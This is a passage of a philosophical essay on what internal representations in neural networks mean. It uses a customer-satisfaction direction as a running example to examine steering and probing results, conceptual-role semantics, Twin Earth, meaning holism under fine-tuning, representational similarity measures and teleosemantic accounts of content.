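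Some supposedly "dead" directions support this. Their value never rises on any text in the researchers' collection, so they can't be labelled by their inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of them and used their outputs to guess which inputs might activate them. They activated 62% of those in the main stream of activations that runs through the layers, but only 9.1% of those from the smaller networks inside each layer. A researcher who looked only at inputs would have wrongly concluded that many of these directions did nothing.

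Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a sharper split. Steering means changing activations to push a model's output towards some topic, and they wanted to know which directions are good for it. They gave each direction two scores, both based on its list of favoured tokens:

- The input score is the share of the tokens with the highest values that are on the list.
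- The output score measures how probable the most favoured token becomes when the value is very high and the model is continuing the neutral phrase "In my experience,".

They sampled 100 directions per layer from two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few directions scored high on both. One early-layer direction had high values on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. A late-layer direction had an output score of 0.81 for "hair" and an input score of zero, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair.

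The two halves of a role can fit together even when one of these scores is low. When Arad and colleagues pushed the "primary" direction very hard, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it were continuing from the word "primary". We would expect this from a state that means "the last word was 'primary'", but the direction gets a low output score because it makes a different word more probable. Likewise, a direction that responded to "her long blonde" and favoured "hair" would have an input score of zero, although its inputs and outputs make sense together. The satisfaction direction, which goes up on "works perfectly" and makes "thank you" more probable, might do badly on the input score for the same reason.

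Without any selection of directions, a short steered text contained 0.5 to 0.6 favoured tokens on average. Keeping only directions with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. On a separate benchmark that also scores fluency and instruction-following, selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another, improvements of 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement, but it compares its results with lower scores from an earlier study.

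Later work also finds that a label that fits a direction's inputs well is a poor guide to its effects. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the directions whose values correlate best with a behaviour are not the best for steering it. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* found only a weak association (0.298, where 1 is perfect agreement) between how interpretable a set of directions is and how well it steers. The association disappeared among the directions that change next-token probabilities most.

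A probe tests only the input side of a representation's causal role, and steering tests mainly the output side, so either can succeed when the other fails. Suppose activation along a direction is high when a customer is satisfied, but later layers use it only to set how many exclamation marks the model predicts. A researcher using a probe would say that the direction means "satisfied", and one using steering would say that it means "emphatic". Conceptual-role semantics supports neither conclusion, because it makes content depend on the whole role and has no rule for weighing one side against the other.

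### Twin Earth

The main objection to the theory is that relations inside a system don't determine which things outside it the system is about. In Hilary Putnam's example, as Block presents it, the planet Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different substance that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. Someone on Earth and their exact physical duplicate on Twin Earth both have their trousers on fire, think "water puts out fires", and jump into a swimming pool. The word "water" has the same inner role for each, but one is thinking about H₂O and the other about XYZ.

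A neural network could also have a twin. A second company could train a network with the same design and starting weights on the same text, except that a script generated the text and the customers in it never existed. The two networks would end up with identical weights. The direction would track how real people feel in the first network, but in the second there would be nobody for it to be right or wrong about. Its role inside the network can't explain this difference, because that role is the same in both.

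The relations among a network's internal values can also fit several interpretations. Suppose a value in some layer is high when two earlier values are both high, and low otherwise. If high stands for true, the later value means "and". If low stands for true, the later value is true whenever at least one of the earlier ones is, so it means "or". The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so choosing between the interpretations would require looking at how the values connect with the network's inputs and outputs, for instance whether a high value leads the network to answer "yes".

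A simple ordering is even less informative. If we know only that some activations are further along a direction than others, their positions could stand for degrees of satisfaction, temperatures or house prices.

A defender can reply that a large system of relations has far fewer interpretations. If the satisfaction direction meant temperature, something would have to relate to temperature as refunds relate to dissatisfaction. Søgaard bases a version of this argument on translation. The arrangement of word activations is so similar across languages that a program can match up two vocabularies without a dictionary. Søgaard thinks this would be impossible if models had learned only how expressions relate to each other, and infers that the models have at least a weak form of reference.

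The experiments show that real arrangements are irregular enough to rule out most mismatches. But the match is between two sets of representations, and similar internal relations in both would be enough to explain it. Søgaard calls this kind of reference weak because it connects a model with another representation of the world rather than with the world itself. The match also can't determine whether a representation refers to water or XYZ, because an arrangement that matches what people on Earth know about water matches what people on Twin Earth know about XYZ equally well.

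Piantadosi and Hill treat reference to an outside object as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. This works for "and" and "perpetual motion machine", which don't need an outside object. But whether a particular customer is satisfied depends on the customer, so the role of that concept, at least, has to include something outside the network.

### Longer roles and second factors

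Harman's version of the theory includes the outside world in a concept's role. In a passage that Block quotes, he says that what makes something the concept of red is partly its involvement in the perception of red objects. Block calls such roles "long-armed", as opposed to "short-armed" roles, which stop at the skin. For a language model, a long-armed role would extend through the text to the people who wrote it and the things they were writing about. The twin networks would then have different roles, because only one of them is connected to customers in this way.

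Block objects that Harman has to keep adjusting the long-armed role. Suppose an astronaut lands in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home, "Surrounded by water." The astronaut's word is now connected with XYZ, so on this account the message should be true, but Putnam and Harman agree that it is false. Harman therefore says that the role involves the substance the word refers to in normal contexts. Many people also can't tell an elm from a beech but still refer to elms when they say "elm", so Harman adds experts' knowledge to the role. Block argues that the outer part of the role is then just a theory of reference. Harman has conceded that inner relations are not enough, and he needs an account of "normal" that doesn't depend on what the word means. Correlational theories had the same difficulty in defining good conditions.

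Block prefers a two-factor theory, in which meaning consists of an inner conceptual role and a separate outer link between the representation and the world. Some other theory has to explain the outer link. The duplicates on Earth and Twin Earth share the inner factor, which is why both jump into a pool, but they differ in the outer one. Block mentions Dretske's complaint that more conceptual role can't make up for a missing connection with the world, and replies that a two-factor theory includes both.

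This is a weaker claim than Harman's, since the inner role no longer determines what a state is about. If the outer factor is correlation, the theory again faces the disjunction problem and the distance problem. Block argues that the inner role still has priority because it settles which theory of reference is correct. People would say that Moses existed even if he turned out to have done none of the things in the Bible, and Block takes this to be a fact about how names work in their thinking. It shows that a name refers through its causal history and not through a description. It's hard to see what the equivalent would be for a direction in a network's middle layer, because there are no judgments about imaginary cases to go on.

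If, after further training, the customer network's later layers still respond to a high value along the direction as before, but satisfied customers no longer cause that value, the theory clearly implies that only the inner factor remains. Whether the direction still means "satisfied" then depends on which factor the manager cares about, and the theory doesn't determine which one that should be.

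### Correspondences that the network exploits

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, tries another way of connecting inner relations with the world. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. In a rat's brain, for example, each "place cell" is active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite each other, so the links between the cells mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. Williams agrees that such correspondences are far too common to give a state content by themselves. They give it content only if the system exploits them, which involves two conditions.

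One condition is that later processing must respond to the relation among the internal states. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the shade of a neuron. Language models respond to some relations among their activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a vector to an activation. Adding the same vector to the activation for China produced "Beijing". The addition made no difference in 37% of cases, so this is at most part of how the model finds capitals.

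The other condition is that the correspondence must help explain the system's success at its tasks. The distances between some points in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match would not help explain how the frog catches flies. Language models raise a more serious problem, because patterns among words also mirror patterns in the world. A model's states might match the facts about capital cities only because they match the statistics of how people write about those cities.

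To compare these explanations, Williams proposes adjusting a layer's activations to match one pattern or the other more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more. The patterns differ enough for this test to work. For instance, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", although Canberra is the capital. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, moving activations away from a city's true coordinates made two models worse at naming its country. But they did not compare this with the effect of disturbing word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text.

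In the customer network, a researcher could test this by lowering the value for the polite complainers, bringing it closer to how they feel and further from how they write. If the network then predicted their refund demands better, a correspondence with satisfaction would explain its success better than a correspondence with warm wording. This would be progress on the disjunction problem, but the result depends on which rival interpretations the researcher includes. Some dissatisfied customers will thank the company and leave, and for them a lower value would make the prediction worse. A value that matched the customer's next message would lead to better predictions than one that matched the customer's mood. To support "satisfied", a researcher would have to show that the network computes the mood as a step towards predicting the message.

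Whether an output counts as a success also depends on the network's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. The answer "Warsaw" would then fail at the task of naming capitals but still succeed at the task of predicting what people write. The model's present workings don't settle which task it has, so Williams looks to its training. Pretraining reinforces probable continuations, while fine-tuning on people's ratings of honesty and helpfulness reinforces answers at least partly because they are true. A pretrained model could still exploit a correspondence with the real world to predict text, but the standard of success would be the text.

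Williams therefore gives up the claim that present causal roles fix content independently of training history. On Williams's view, two networks with identical weights could represent different things because they were trained differently, which Piantadosi and Hill denied. Søgaard thinks this leads to absurd results. If a model were already so good that fine-tuning changed none of its weights, its states would still gain new content from the fine-tuning.

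## Whether every change of weights changes what a representation means

Fine-tuning normally does change a network's weights, which creates a different problem for the view that causal role fixes content. The role of the satisfaction direction in the customer network depends on many weights leading into and out of it. If the direction's content is simply that role, a single training step could change what it means.

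The problem is a form of holism, which already made trouble for words like "tiger". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), holists think that a change in the meaning of any word changes the meanings of all the others. The version for networks goes like this:

1. A state's content is its causal role.
2. That role includes all the state's connections with inputs, outputs and other states.
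3. Every step of training changes some of those connections.
4. So no state keeps its content through a step of training.

If this is right, the satisfaction direction stopped meaning "satisfied" after the first small update. We couldn't even say that it had become less accurate, because it would have no lasting content to be accurate about. The same problem arises for people. Someone who stopped believing that dogs make good pets would now mean something different by "dog" and "pet", so there would be no single claim about which they had changed their mind. Block (1998), in *Holism*, lists three responses, one of which is to accept that changing meanings and changing beliefs are really the same thing, though few holists are satisfied with that response alone.

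The claim about training is close to true. Gradient descent adjusts almost every weight, and an adjustment usually alters some output at least slightly. Engineers sometimes freeze a network's early layers, in which case the same chats still raise the direction's value, but its effects on later layers change. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to look at the other two premises.

### Which connections count

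Molecularists hold that only a few of a word's connections give it its meaning. The meaning of "kill", for example, might depend on little besides "cause" and "die". If the same were true of networks, training could alter thousands of a state's connections without changing its content. But molecularists need a way to tell the connections that give meaning from the ones that don't.

Philosophers have traditionally distinguished analytic sentences from synthetic ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives an example of each. "Pediatricians are doctors" is analytic because the meanings of its words are enough to make it true, whereas "Pediatricians are rich" is synthetic because its truth also depends on how much money pediatricians have.

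W. V. Quine attacked this distinction in 1951. He argued that attempts to define "analytic" are circular because they rely on two words having the same meaning, which needs explaining just as much. He also argued that people test a whole body of theory against experience together. They can respond to a surprising observation by giving up any of several sentences, so no sentence is true by meaning alone and safe from revision.

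In their 1992 book *Holism*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used Quine's conclusion to argue that a theory on which some connections contribute to meaning has no principled reason to exclude the rest. They also thought holism was intolerable, so they preferred to say that none of these connections contribute. Each word would then get its meaning separately, most likely from its causal links with the world. This avoids holism but brings back the disjunction problem.

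Nothing in a network marks which connections give a representation its meaning either, and a connection's strength is a poor guide. Suppose the company's agents always mention the loyalty scheme to happy customers. A high value along the satisfaction direction might then make the words "loyalty scheme" much more probable, though the meaning of "satisfied" has nothing to do with loyalty schemes. If the company dropped the scheme and retrained the network, that strong connection would disappear, but it would be odd to conclude that the direction no longer meant "satisfied".

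The step from "some connections count" to "all connections count" is weaker than it looks. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but plenty of people are clearly not bald. Similarly, the loyalty scheme could be clearly irrelevant to the direction's content even if other connections were borderline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have become more hopeful in recent decades about reviving some version of the analytic/synthetic distinction, though the proposals remain controversial. For networks, there is no account of why one connection is central and another peripheral.

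### From a new role to a new content

Holists can also deny that content is identical to role. Content might depend on role as the winner of an election depends on the votes. Every vote counts, but one more vote rarely changes the winner. Similarly, all of a state's connections could help determine its content, even if many different sets of connections would determine the same content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that arguments for holism usually have to assume that every change in what determines a meaning changes the meaning. According to *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, holism's defenders take its instability for granted as often as its critics do. Without the assumption, a change in the weights doesn't imply that any content has changed.

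The comparison with an election helps only if a rule determines contents from roles, as one determines winners from votes, and nobody has supplied such a rule for networks. Eric Lormand suggested instead that each symbol has several meanings at once, so that some can stay the same when others change. Margolis and Laurence reply that several meanings are unstable for much the same reason as a single meaning.

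### Similar meanings and shared dimensions

Many holists hold that two people never mean exactly the same thing by "cat", but mean nearly the same thing, which is enough for them to understand each other. It is hard to say what makes the meanings similar. Holists can't just answer that both people believe that cats are mammals and are usually smaller than dogs, because that assumes the two people mean the same by "mammal" and "dog", which a holist must deny.

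According to Paul Churchland's state-space semantics, two activations are similar in content if they are close together in activation space. Within a single network, similarity of meaning is then a measurable distance.

Comparing two networks is harder. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, quote the objection from Fodor and Lepore's book that positions in two spaces are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions. If the dimensions have meanings, such as blueness or height, we first have to establish that a dimension of one space means the same as a dimension of the other. Fodor and Lepore called this "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".

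The objection also applies to one network before and after fine-tuning. The 300th entry of an activation vector may no longer do what it did before, so comparing the two versions entry by entry may be misleading, even though their vectors have the same length.

Laakso and Cottrell's work later prompted Churchland to drop the idea that the axes have meanings. In a 1998 passage quoted in Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), he wrote that a point gets its content from its position relative to the other contentful points and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

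### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell proposed ignoring the axes and comparing distances. They feed the same inputs to both networks, measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means the two arrangements have the same shape, whatever their size, position or orientation. The networks needn't have the same number of units. The method also avoids the circularity about cats and mammals, because it labels each point by the input that produced it and not by a meaning.

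They tried this on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a list of light intensities at different wavelengths. They encoded these lists in several ways, which they likened to species with different senses. One encoding, the "sequential" one, gave only the sample's number in a list ordered by colour.

In the first experiment, every network had three hidden units (the units between input and output). Correlations between networks that used the same encoding but started from different random weights were above 0.87. Across the three encodings based on light, the correlations were still above 0.8. But two of those encodings were almost perfectly correlated before any training, so some of the agreement came from the inputs.

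The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for both the main light encoding and the sequential one. The hidden activations' correlations with the inputs averaged only 0.232 and 0.333, respectively, so the activations were not just copies of the inputs. This is good evidence that networks with different dimensions can arrange the same inputs in nearly the same way, which answers Fodor and Lepore's objection about dimensions.

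The evidence about different senses is much weaker. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks trained on light and networks trained on list numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell suspected that shorter training caused the low correlation. They still concluded that their measure works regardless of how the inputs are encoded, but a correlation of 0.3 is too weak to support that.

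The low figure may not count against shared content either, because both kinds of network sorted colours into the same five groups. Shea discusses a 2000 version of the study, which ranked pairs of samples by distance, and argues that a high score is sufficient for shared content but not necessary. Two networks could each have a cluster of activations for red and another for blue, but with the clusters arranged differently relative to one another. On Shea's theory, the clusters are the vehicles of content, and their arrangement is not part of that content. Even a high score shows shared content only because the networks learned the same task on the same samples, so the inference depends partly on facts outside the networks.

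### A rotated network

Suppose one layer of the customer network has activations with only two entries. The first is positive for satisfied customers and negative for dissatisfied ones. The second is positive if the customer's problem is urgent and negative if it isn't. The next layer computes a score for a message of thanks by multiplying the first entry by 3 and subtracting the second.

A change to the weights leading into the layer can rotate the whole space by 90 degrees, so that an activation (x, y) becomes (−y, x). If we rotate the later weights to match, the score is now the first entry plus 3 times the second. We leave the probe unchanged, so it still reads the first entry.

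| Customer | Activation before | Activation after | Probe before | Probe after | Score for thanks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, urgent | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Satisfied, not urgent | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Dissatisfied, urgent | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 | −7 |
| Dissatisfied, not urgent | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 | −5 |

The network's outputs and the distances between its activations are unchanged. But the probe, which was positive for satisfied customers, is now positive for customers whose problem isn't urgent. Its accuracy at detecting satisfaction has fallen from four out of four to two out of four, which is no better than guessing.

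The network still has its concept of a satisfied customer, but now in the second entry. Baker and colleagues note that researchers generally treat information as more usable if a linear readout can recover it, and by that standard information about satisfaction is as usable as before. The old direction now has a different content. It correlates with the absence of urgency, and the later weights use it that way too. So it would be correct to tell the manager both that the direction no longer means "satisfied" and that the network's concept of satisfaction is unchanged.

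If the activations rotate but the later weights don't change to match, the score for a satisfied customer with an urgent problem falls from 5 to −5, and the score for a dissatisfied customer with no urgent problem rises from −5 to 5. The layer contains as much information as before, but the later computation uses it wrongly, much as someone wearing prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of an object.

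An exact rotation isn't possible in every layer. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately, so a rotation before the function generally can't be undone after it. Two units in such a layer can still swap places along with their weights, and a probe left at one unit's old position will then read the other unit's property.

### Similarity measures and stitching

Landau and Keren describe kernel alignment, a measure that researchers now use to compare large models. It works much like Laakso and Cottrell's, with a table of similarities between inputs in place of a list of distances. In the simplest version, X is a table with one activation per row, and the similarities are K = XXᵀ. Rotating every activation replaces X with XR, where R is the rotation, and the similarities become

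(XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

because RRᵀ, a rotation followed by its reverse, changes nothing. Kernel alignment therefore gives the rotated network a perfect score, and it would never reveal that the probe had stopped working.

A perfect score also doesn't determine what the networks represent. Landau and Keren argue that matching arrangements don't explain why a state represents one thing and not another. Two networks could match completely in which chats they treat as similar, whether both sort them by satisfaction or both by warm wording.

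Distances can also change when the network's outputs do not. Multiplying the urgency entry in the original two-entry network by 100, and dividing the later weight on it by 100, leaves every output the same. But the distance between the two satisfied customers grows from 2 to 200, and across the four customers the correlation between old and new distances is −0.34. A researcher who looked only at distances would think the representation had changed completely. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn of a similar risk in neuroscience, where they trace some contradictory findings to mistaken inferences about mechanism from similarity scores. Shea suggests measuring how much difference a distance makes to the next layer, which would remove the problem in this example.

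Stitching tests the use of activations more directly. A researcher takes the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, and trains a small map to connect them. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use the other network's activations. Both the rotated and the rescaled network would pass this test perfectly, because the map would only have to turn activations by 90 degrees for the first and multiply an entry by 100 for the second.

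The map must be simple, because a complex one could perform computations that should be left to the later layers. Even with a simple map, stitching can succeed when the two representations differ in content. If satisfied customers and warm wording nearly always occur together in the training chats, the map could connect a network that tracks customer satisfaction with one that tracks warm wording. The stitched network would perform well on most chats but fail on politely worded complaints.

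### How similar is similar enough

Strict holists are right that small changes spread widely, but the effects can be tiny. In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) built models that place words according to the other words that appear near them. They built one from a Gertrude Stein novel of about 522,000 words, then added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words and rebuilt it. All the similarity scores they list for "know" changed, with "understand", for example, going from 0.95231 to 0.95284, but the nine nearest neighbours of "know" stayed the same, in the same order.

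By contrast, all nine of the nearest neighbours of "glass" changed, with "saucer" and "waiter" replacing "chandeliers" and "prisms". Stein uses the word twice and Hemingway five times. In a larger model, adding 21 million words of philosophy to 143 million words of Wikipedia changed none of the ten nearest neighbours of "can" and three of the ten for "atomism".

These results suggest that common words are stable and rare ones are not. They don't show what further training does to an existing network, because Grindrod and colleagues built each model from scratch. They also leave it unclear whether "atomism", which keeps seven of its ten neighbours, still has the same meaning.

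Grindrod and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this. Communication might succeed by degrees, so that no threshold is needed. Someone who says they like peas and is then served marrowfat peas has been understood fairly well but not perfectly. Or there might be a threshold that researchers could find by observing when people complain of being misunderstood. Neither proposal gives a number that applies to every case.

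Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, think that similarity can't replace sameness. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but if Nixon is in a coma, "Nixon is dead" is false. Things are also always similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which. A landscape with a tiger in it is very similar to the same landscape without one, but only the first is dangerous because of the tiger.

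A high overall similarity score can hide a serious difference, as the polite complainers show. Suppose one network gives the value 1 to 500 satisfied customers and −1 to 500 dissatisfied ones. A second network does the same, except that it also gives 1 to the 50 dissatisfied customers who are polite. The correlation between the two networks' distances is 0.81, about as high as some of the figures that impressed Laakso and Cottrell. But a company using the second network to find unhappy customers who are too polite to say so would miss all of them.

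Shea defends similarity against the charge that it makes no sense without sameness. On Laakso and Cottrell's measure, sameness would be a score of 1, which real networks could reach in principle even if they hardly ever do. This seems right, but it doesn't help to choose a lower threshold. With any lower threshold, small changes can also add up over training. A state that means the same after each step as before it must mean the same at the end as at the start, but a state that only stays similar at each step can end up very different. Each saved version of a network could score 0.99 against the one before, while the last scored 0.3 against the first. Anyone monitoring a fine-tuned network should therefore compare it with the original as well as with the previous version.

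They also have to decide which differences matter. Akeel Bilgrami's view of human communication suggests one way. Only some of a person's beliefs about sugar are relevant when someone offers it with coffee, so two people can mean the same by "sugar" there even if they disagree about where it comes from. A company could likewise compare only the chats and effects that matter for refunds. The answer would then depend on a purpose. Landau and Keren question whether it is coherent to assess content without reference to a task, and the engineers have trained the customer network for two tasks.

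## Selection history as what fixes content

According to teleosemantics, a state's function depends on how the state came to exist. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a side effect. In the 1980s Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske each argued that internal states can have functions of this kind, and that a state's content depends on those functions.

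A thing can have a historical function that it can't perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a damaged pineal gland that can't secrete the hormone melatonin. On the historical definition, the gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, because natural selection preserved earlier glands for doing so. If its function were just its present causal role, nothing would be wrong with it. Functions can also lapse, so some theorists count only recent selection. The emu's distant ancestors flew with their forelimbs, but flight has not helped emus for a very long time.

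Misrepresentation is then a kind of failure to perform a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, use the example of neurons in the visual cortex that evolved to detect edges. Such a neuron misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge or fails to fire when there is one.

### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet that an experimenter flicks past. The same state in its visual system triggers the snap in both cases. On a correlational account, it is hard to call the snap at the pellet a mistake, because pellets cause the state as reliably as flies do. Teleosemantics can distinguish the two cases by their role in selection. Frogs have this state because it helped their ancestors to eat, and swallowing pellets did not help frogs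 reproduce.

This still doesn't determine what the state means. There are three popular candidates, and they disagree about which snaps are mistakes.

| What the frog snaps at | If the state means "fly" | If it means "frog food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small edible moth | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A lead pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
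| An experimenter's hand | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog represents its target as a fly or as a small dark moving thing. If, in the frog's pond, all flies were small dark moving things and vice versa, then snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other.

A second difficulty remains even if the properties sometimes occur separately. In Neander's example, a new form of haemoglobin spread through a population of antelopes. It increased their oxygen uptake, which let them climb to richer summer pasture, and this improved their health and chances of breeding. Each step helped the new form spread, so each is a candidate for its function. Similarly, the frog's state responded to small dark moving things, which led to the capture of flies and so to nourishment. To say what the state means, a theorist has to explain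 why one of these steps matters more than the others.

### Millikan's consumers and Neander's producers

Millikan chooses the step by looking at what uses the state. On this theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, which have evolved or learned to work together. Beavers slap the water with their tails, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger nearby, so the slap means that there is danger here and now. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that moves the tongue. The consumer's job is to get food into the frog, and in the past it has done this only when the state coincided with food. The state therefore means "frog food", and the frog is wrong about the pellet.

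Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a general rule for what a state represents. If a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's purpose is to achieve E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B achieves E. Vervet monkeys, for example, look up when they hear one kind of alarm call. Looking up protects them if there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle".

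Papineau supposes that most of these calls are false alarms set off by clouds and aeroplanes. Such a system could still evolve, since a wasted glance does little harm and missing an eagle may be fatal. The call would still mean "eagle", because only the glances at real eagles are useful. On Papineau's view, a low value along the satisfaction direction could likewise mean "dissatisfied" even if most low values are wrong because dissatisfied customers are so rare.

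Lucky success doesn't make a state correct either. Suppose a thirsty monkey heads for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. Its belief about the stream is false, even though acting on it led the monkey to water.

Fixing content by the consumer's needs can give strange results, however. A diseased fly would not have helped the frog, nor would a healthy one with a crow beside it. Neander objects that on Millikan's theory the state should therefore mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system can't have the function of producing a state with this content, because it receives no information about infections or crows. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the producer also helps to fix the content.

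Paul Pietroski's objection concerns imaginary creatures called kimu. Because of a mutation, red things put some of them in a brain state they enjoy, so each morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means "no snorf here". But a kimu would happily walk into a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag, and might not even recognise a snorf. It seems much more natural to say that the state means "red".

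Neander's own theory gives this result because it bases content on the function of the system that produces the representation. A visual system has the function of responding to certain causes by going into certain states, and those states represent those causes. The frog's eye doesn't respond to how nourishing an object is, and natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The frog's state therefore means "small dark moving thing", and the frog is right about the pellet. Errors are still possible, since a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will attack an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Neander also argues that this content fits the science of vision, according to which an animal represents how things look before it represents anything deeper about them.

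Light from the fly also causes the frog's state. Neander excludes the light from the state's content because frogs evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

In the customer network, the earlier layers produce the satisfaction direction's values and the later layers consume them. Millikan's theory seems to favour the content "satisfied". Neander's theory, which might seem to favour "warmly worded", also allows "satisfied", provided that training favoured the response to wording as a means of responding to satisfaction. This is because being satisfied causes customers to write as they do, whereas being nourishing doesn't cause a fly to look small and dark. The earlier layers therefore respond to satisfaction by way of the wording, much as the frog responds to the object by way of the light. Whether training favoured the response for that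 reason depends on what the loss rewards.

The consumer in a network usually only produces more internal states, which Papineau doesn't see as a problem. Part of the visual system detects edges, and a later part uses its output to build representations of whole objects. The first part's states mean "edge" because the second part treats them in a way appropriate to edges. It is less clear what a state means when several consumers use it differently. One later layer might use the satisfaction direction to predict refund demands, and another might use it to predict exclamation marks. Partly for such reasons, Shea's version of teleosemantics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, does without separate producers and consumers.

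### Dretske on learning

Frogs are born with the state that makes them snap, but the customer network acquired its satisfaction direction through training. Dretske's work after his 1981 book deals with acquired states. He held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. To indicate that something is so is to carry the information that it is so.

In 1986 Dretske raised a problem for this idea, using bacteria that are killed by oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up into oxygen that kills them. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but their function may instead be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case there is no error. Dretske suggested that determinate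 content requires an ability to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. This seems too strict, because it would deny determinate content to perceptual states that an animal is born with.

By 1988 Dretske had apparently dropped this general requirement, but he still thought content could explain behaviour only if it came from learning. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on.

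1. Some state in the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, but doesn't yet affect what the rat does.
2. Pressing the lever brings food when the light is on, and not otherwise.
3. As a result, the state comes to cause lever-pressing, and it does so because it indicates that the light is on.
4. The state now has the function of indicating that the light is on, so it misrepresents if something else sets it off.

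Dretske calls the third step recruitment. It gives content a role in explaining behaviour, since the rat now presses the lever because of what the state indicated.

Gradient descent does something similar. Consider a single weight, w, that connects the satisfaction direction to a prediction of the next message. Let a be 1 if the value along the direction is high and −1 if it is low. Let t be 1 if the next message is one of thanks and 0 if it is a demand for a refund, and let p be the probability that the network gives to thanks. With the usual loss for such predictions, each chat changes the weight by

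Δw = η(t − p)a

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the steps. At first w is 0 and p is 0.5. To keep things simple, suppose that every satisfied customer sends thanks next and every dissatisfied one demands a refund. In the familiar 1,000 chats, the changes are as follows:

- 450 satisfied customers with a high value: (1 − 0.5) × 1 = +0.5, times η
- 450 dissatisfied customers with a low value: (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = +0.5, times η
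- 50 polite complainers with a high value: (0 − 0.5) × 1 = −0.5, times η
- 50 satisfied customers with a low value: (1 − 0.5) × (−1) = −0.5, times η

The average change is +0.4η, so the connection grows. If the direction carried no information about the next message, the changes would cancel out and the weight would stay at 0. The network therefore comes to use the direction because of what it indicates, as recruitment requires.

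The arithmetic also shows how a response to a polite complaint can be an error. Chats with polite complainers pushed the weight down, so the connection exists despite them. The training history therefore gives a reason to exclude polite complainers from the content, which correlation alone could not do.

One complication is that the formula contains the next message and not the customer's mood, so the direction might have been recruited to indicate "thanks are coming" instead of "satisfied". Another is that in Dretske's account, the state indicates something before learning puts it to use. In a network, training adjusts the earlier and later weights at the same time, so it improves the indicator while recruiting it.

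### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

All this assumes that training can give a state a function in the way that natural selection can. Natural selection works on many varied organisms, some of which leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single set of weights, so nothing reproduces or dies out.

Goldstein and Levinstein think gradient descent is a form of selection. Weights that reduce the network's errors are more likely to persist, just as traits that help an organism are. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that mutations are random whereas gradient descent changes weights in a particular direction, but they don't think this difference matters to teleosemantics. In both cases an optimisation process provides a goal, and with it a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing that goal.

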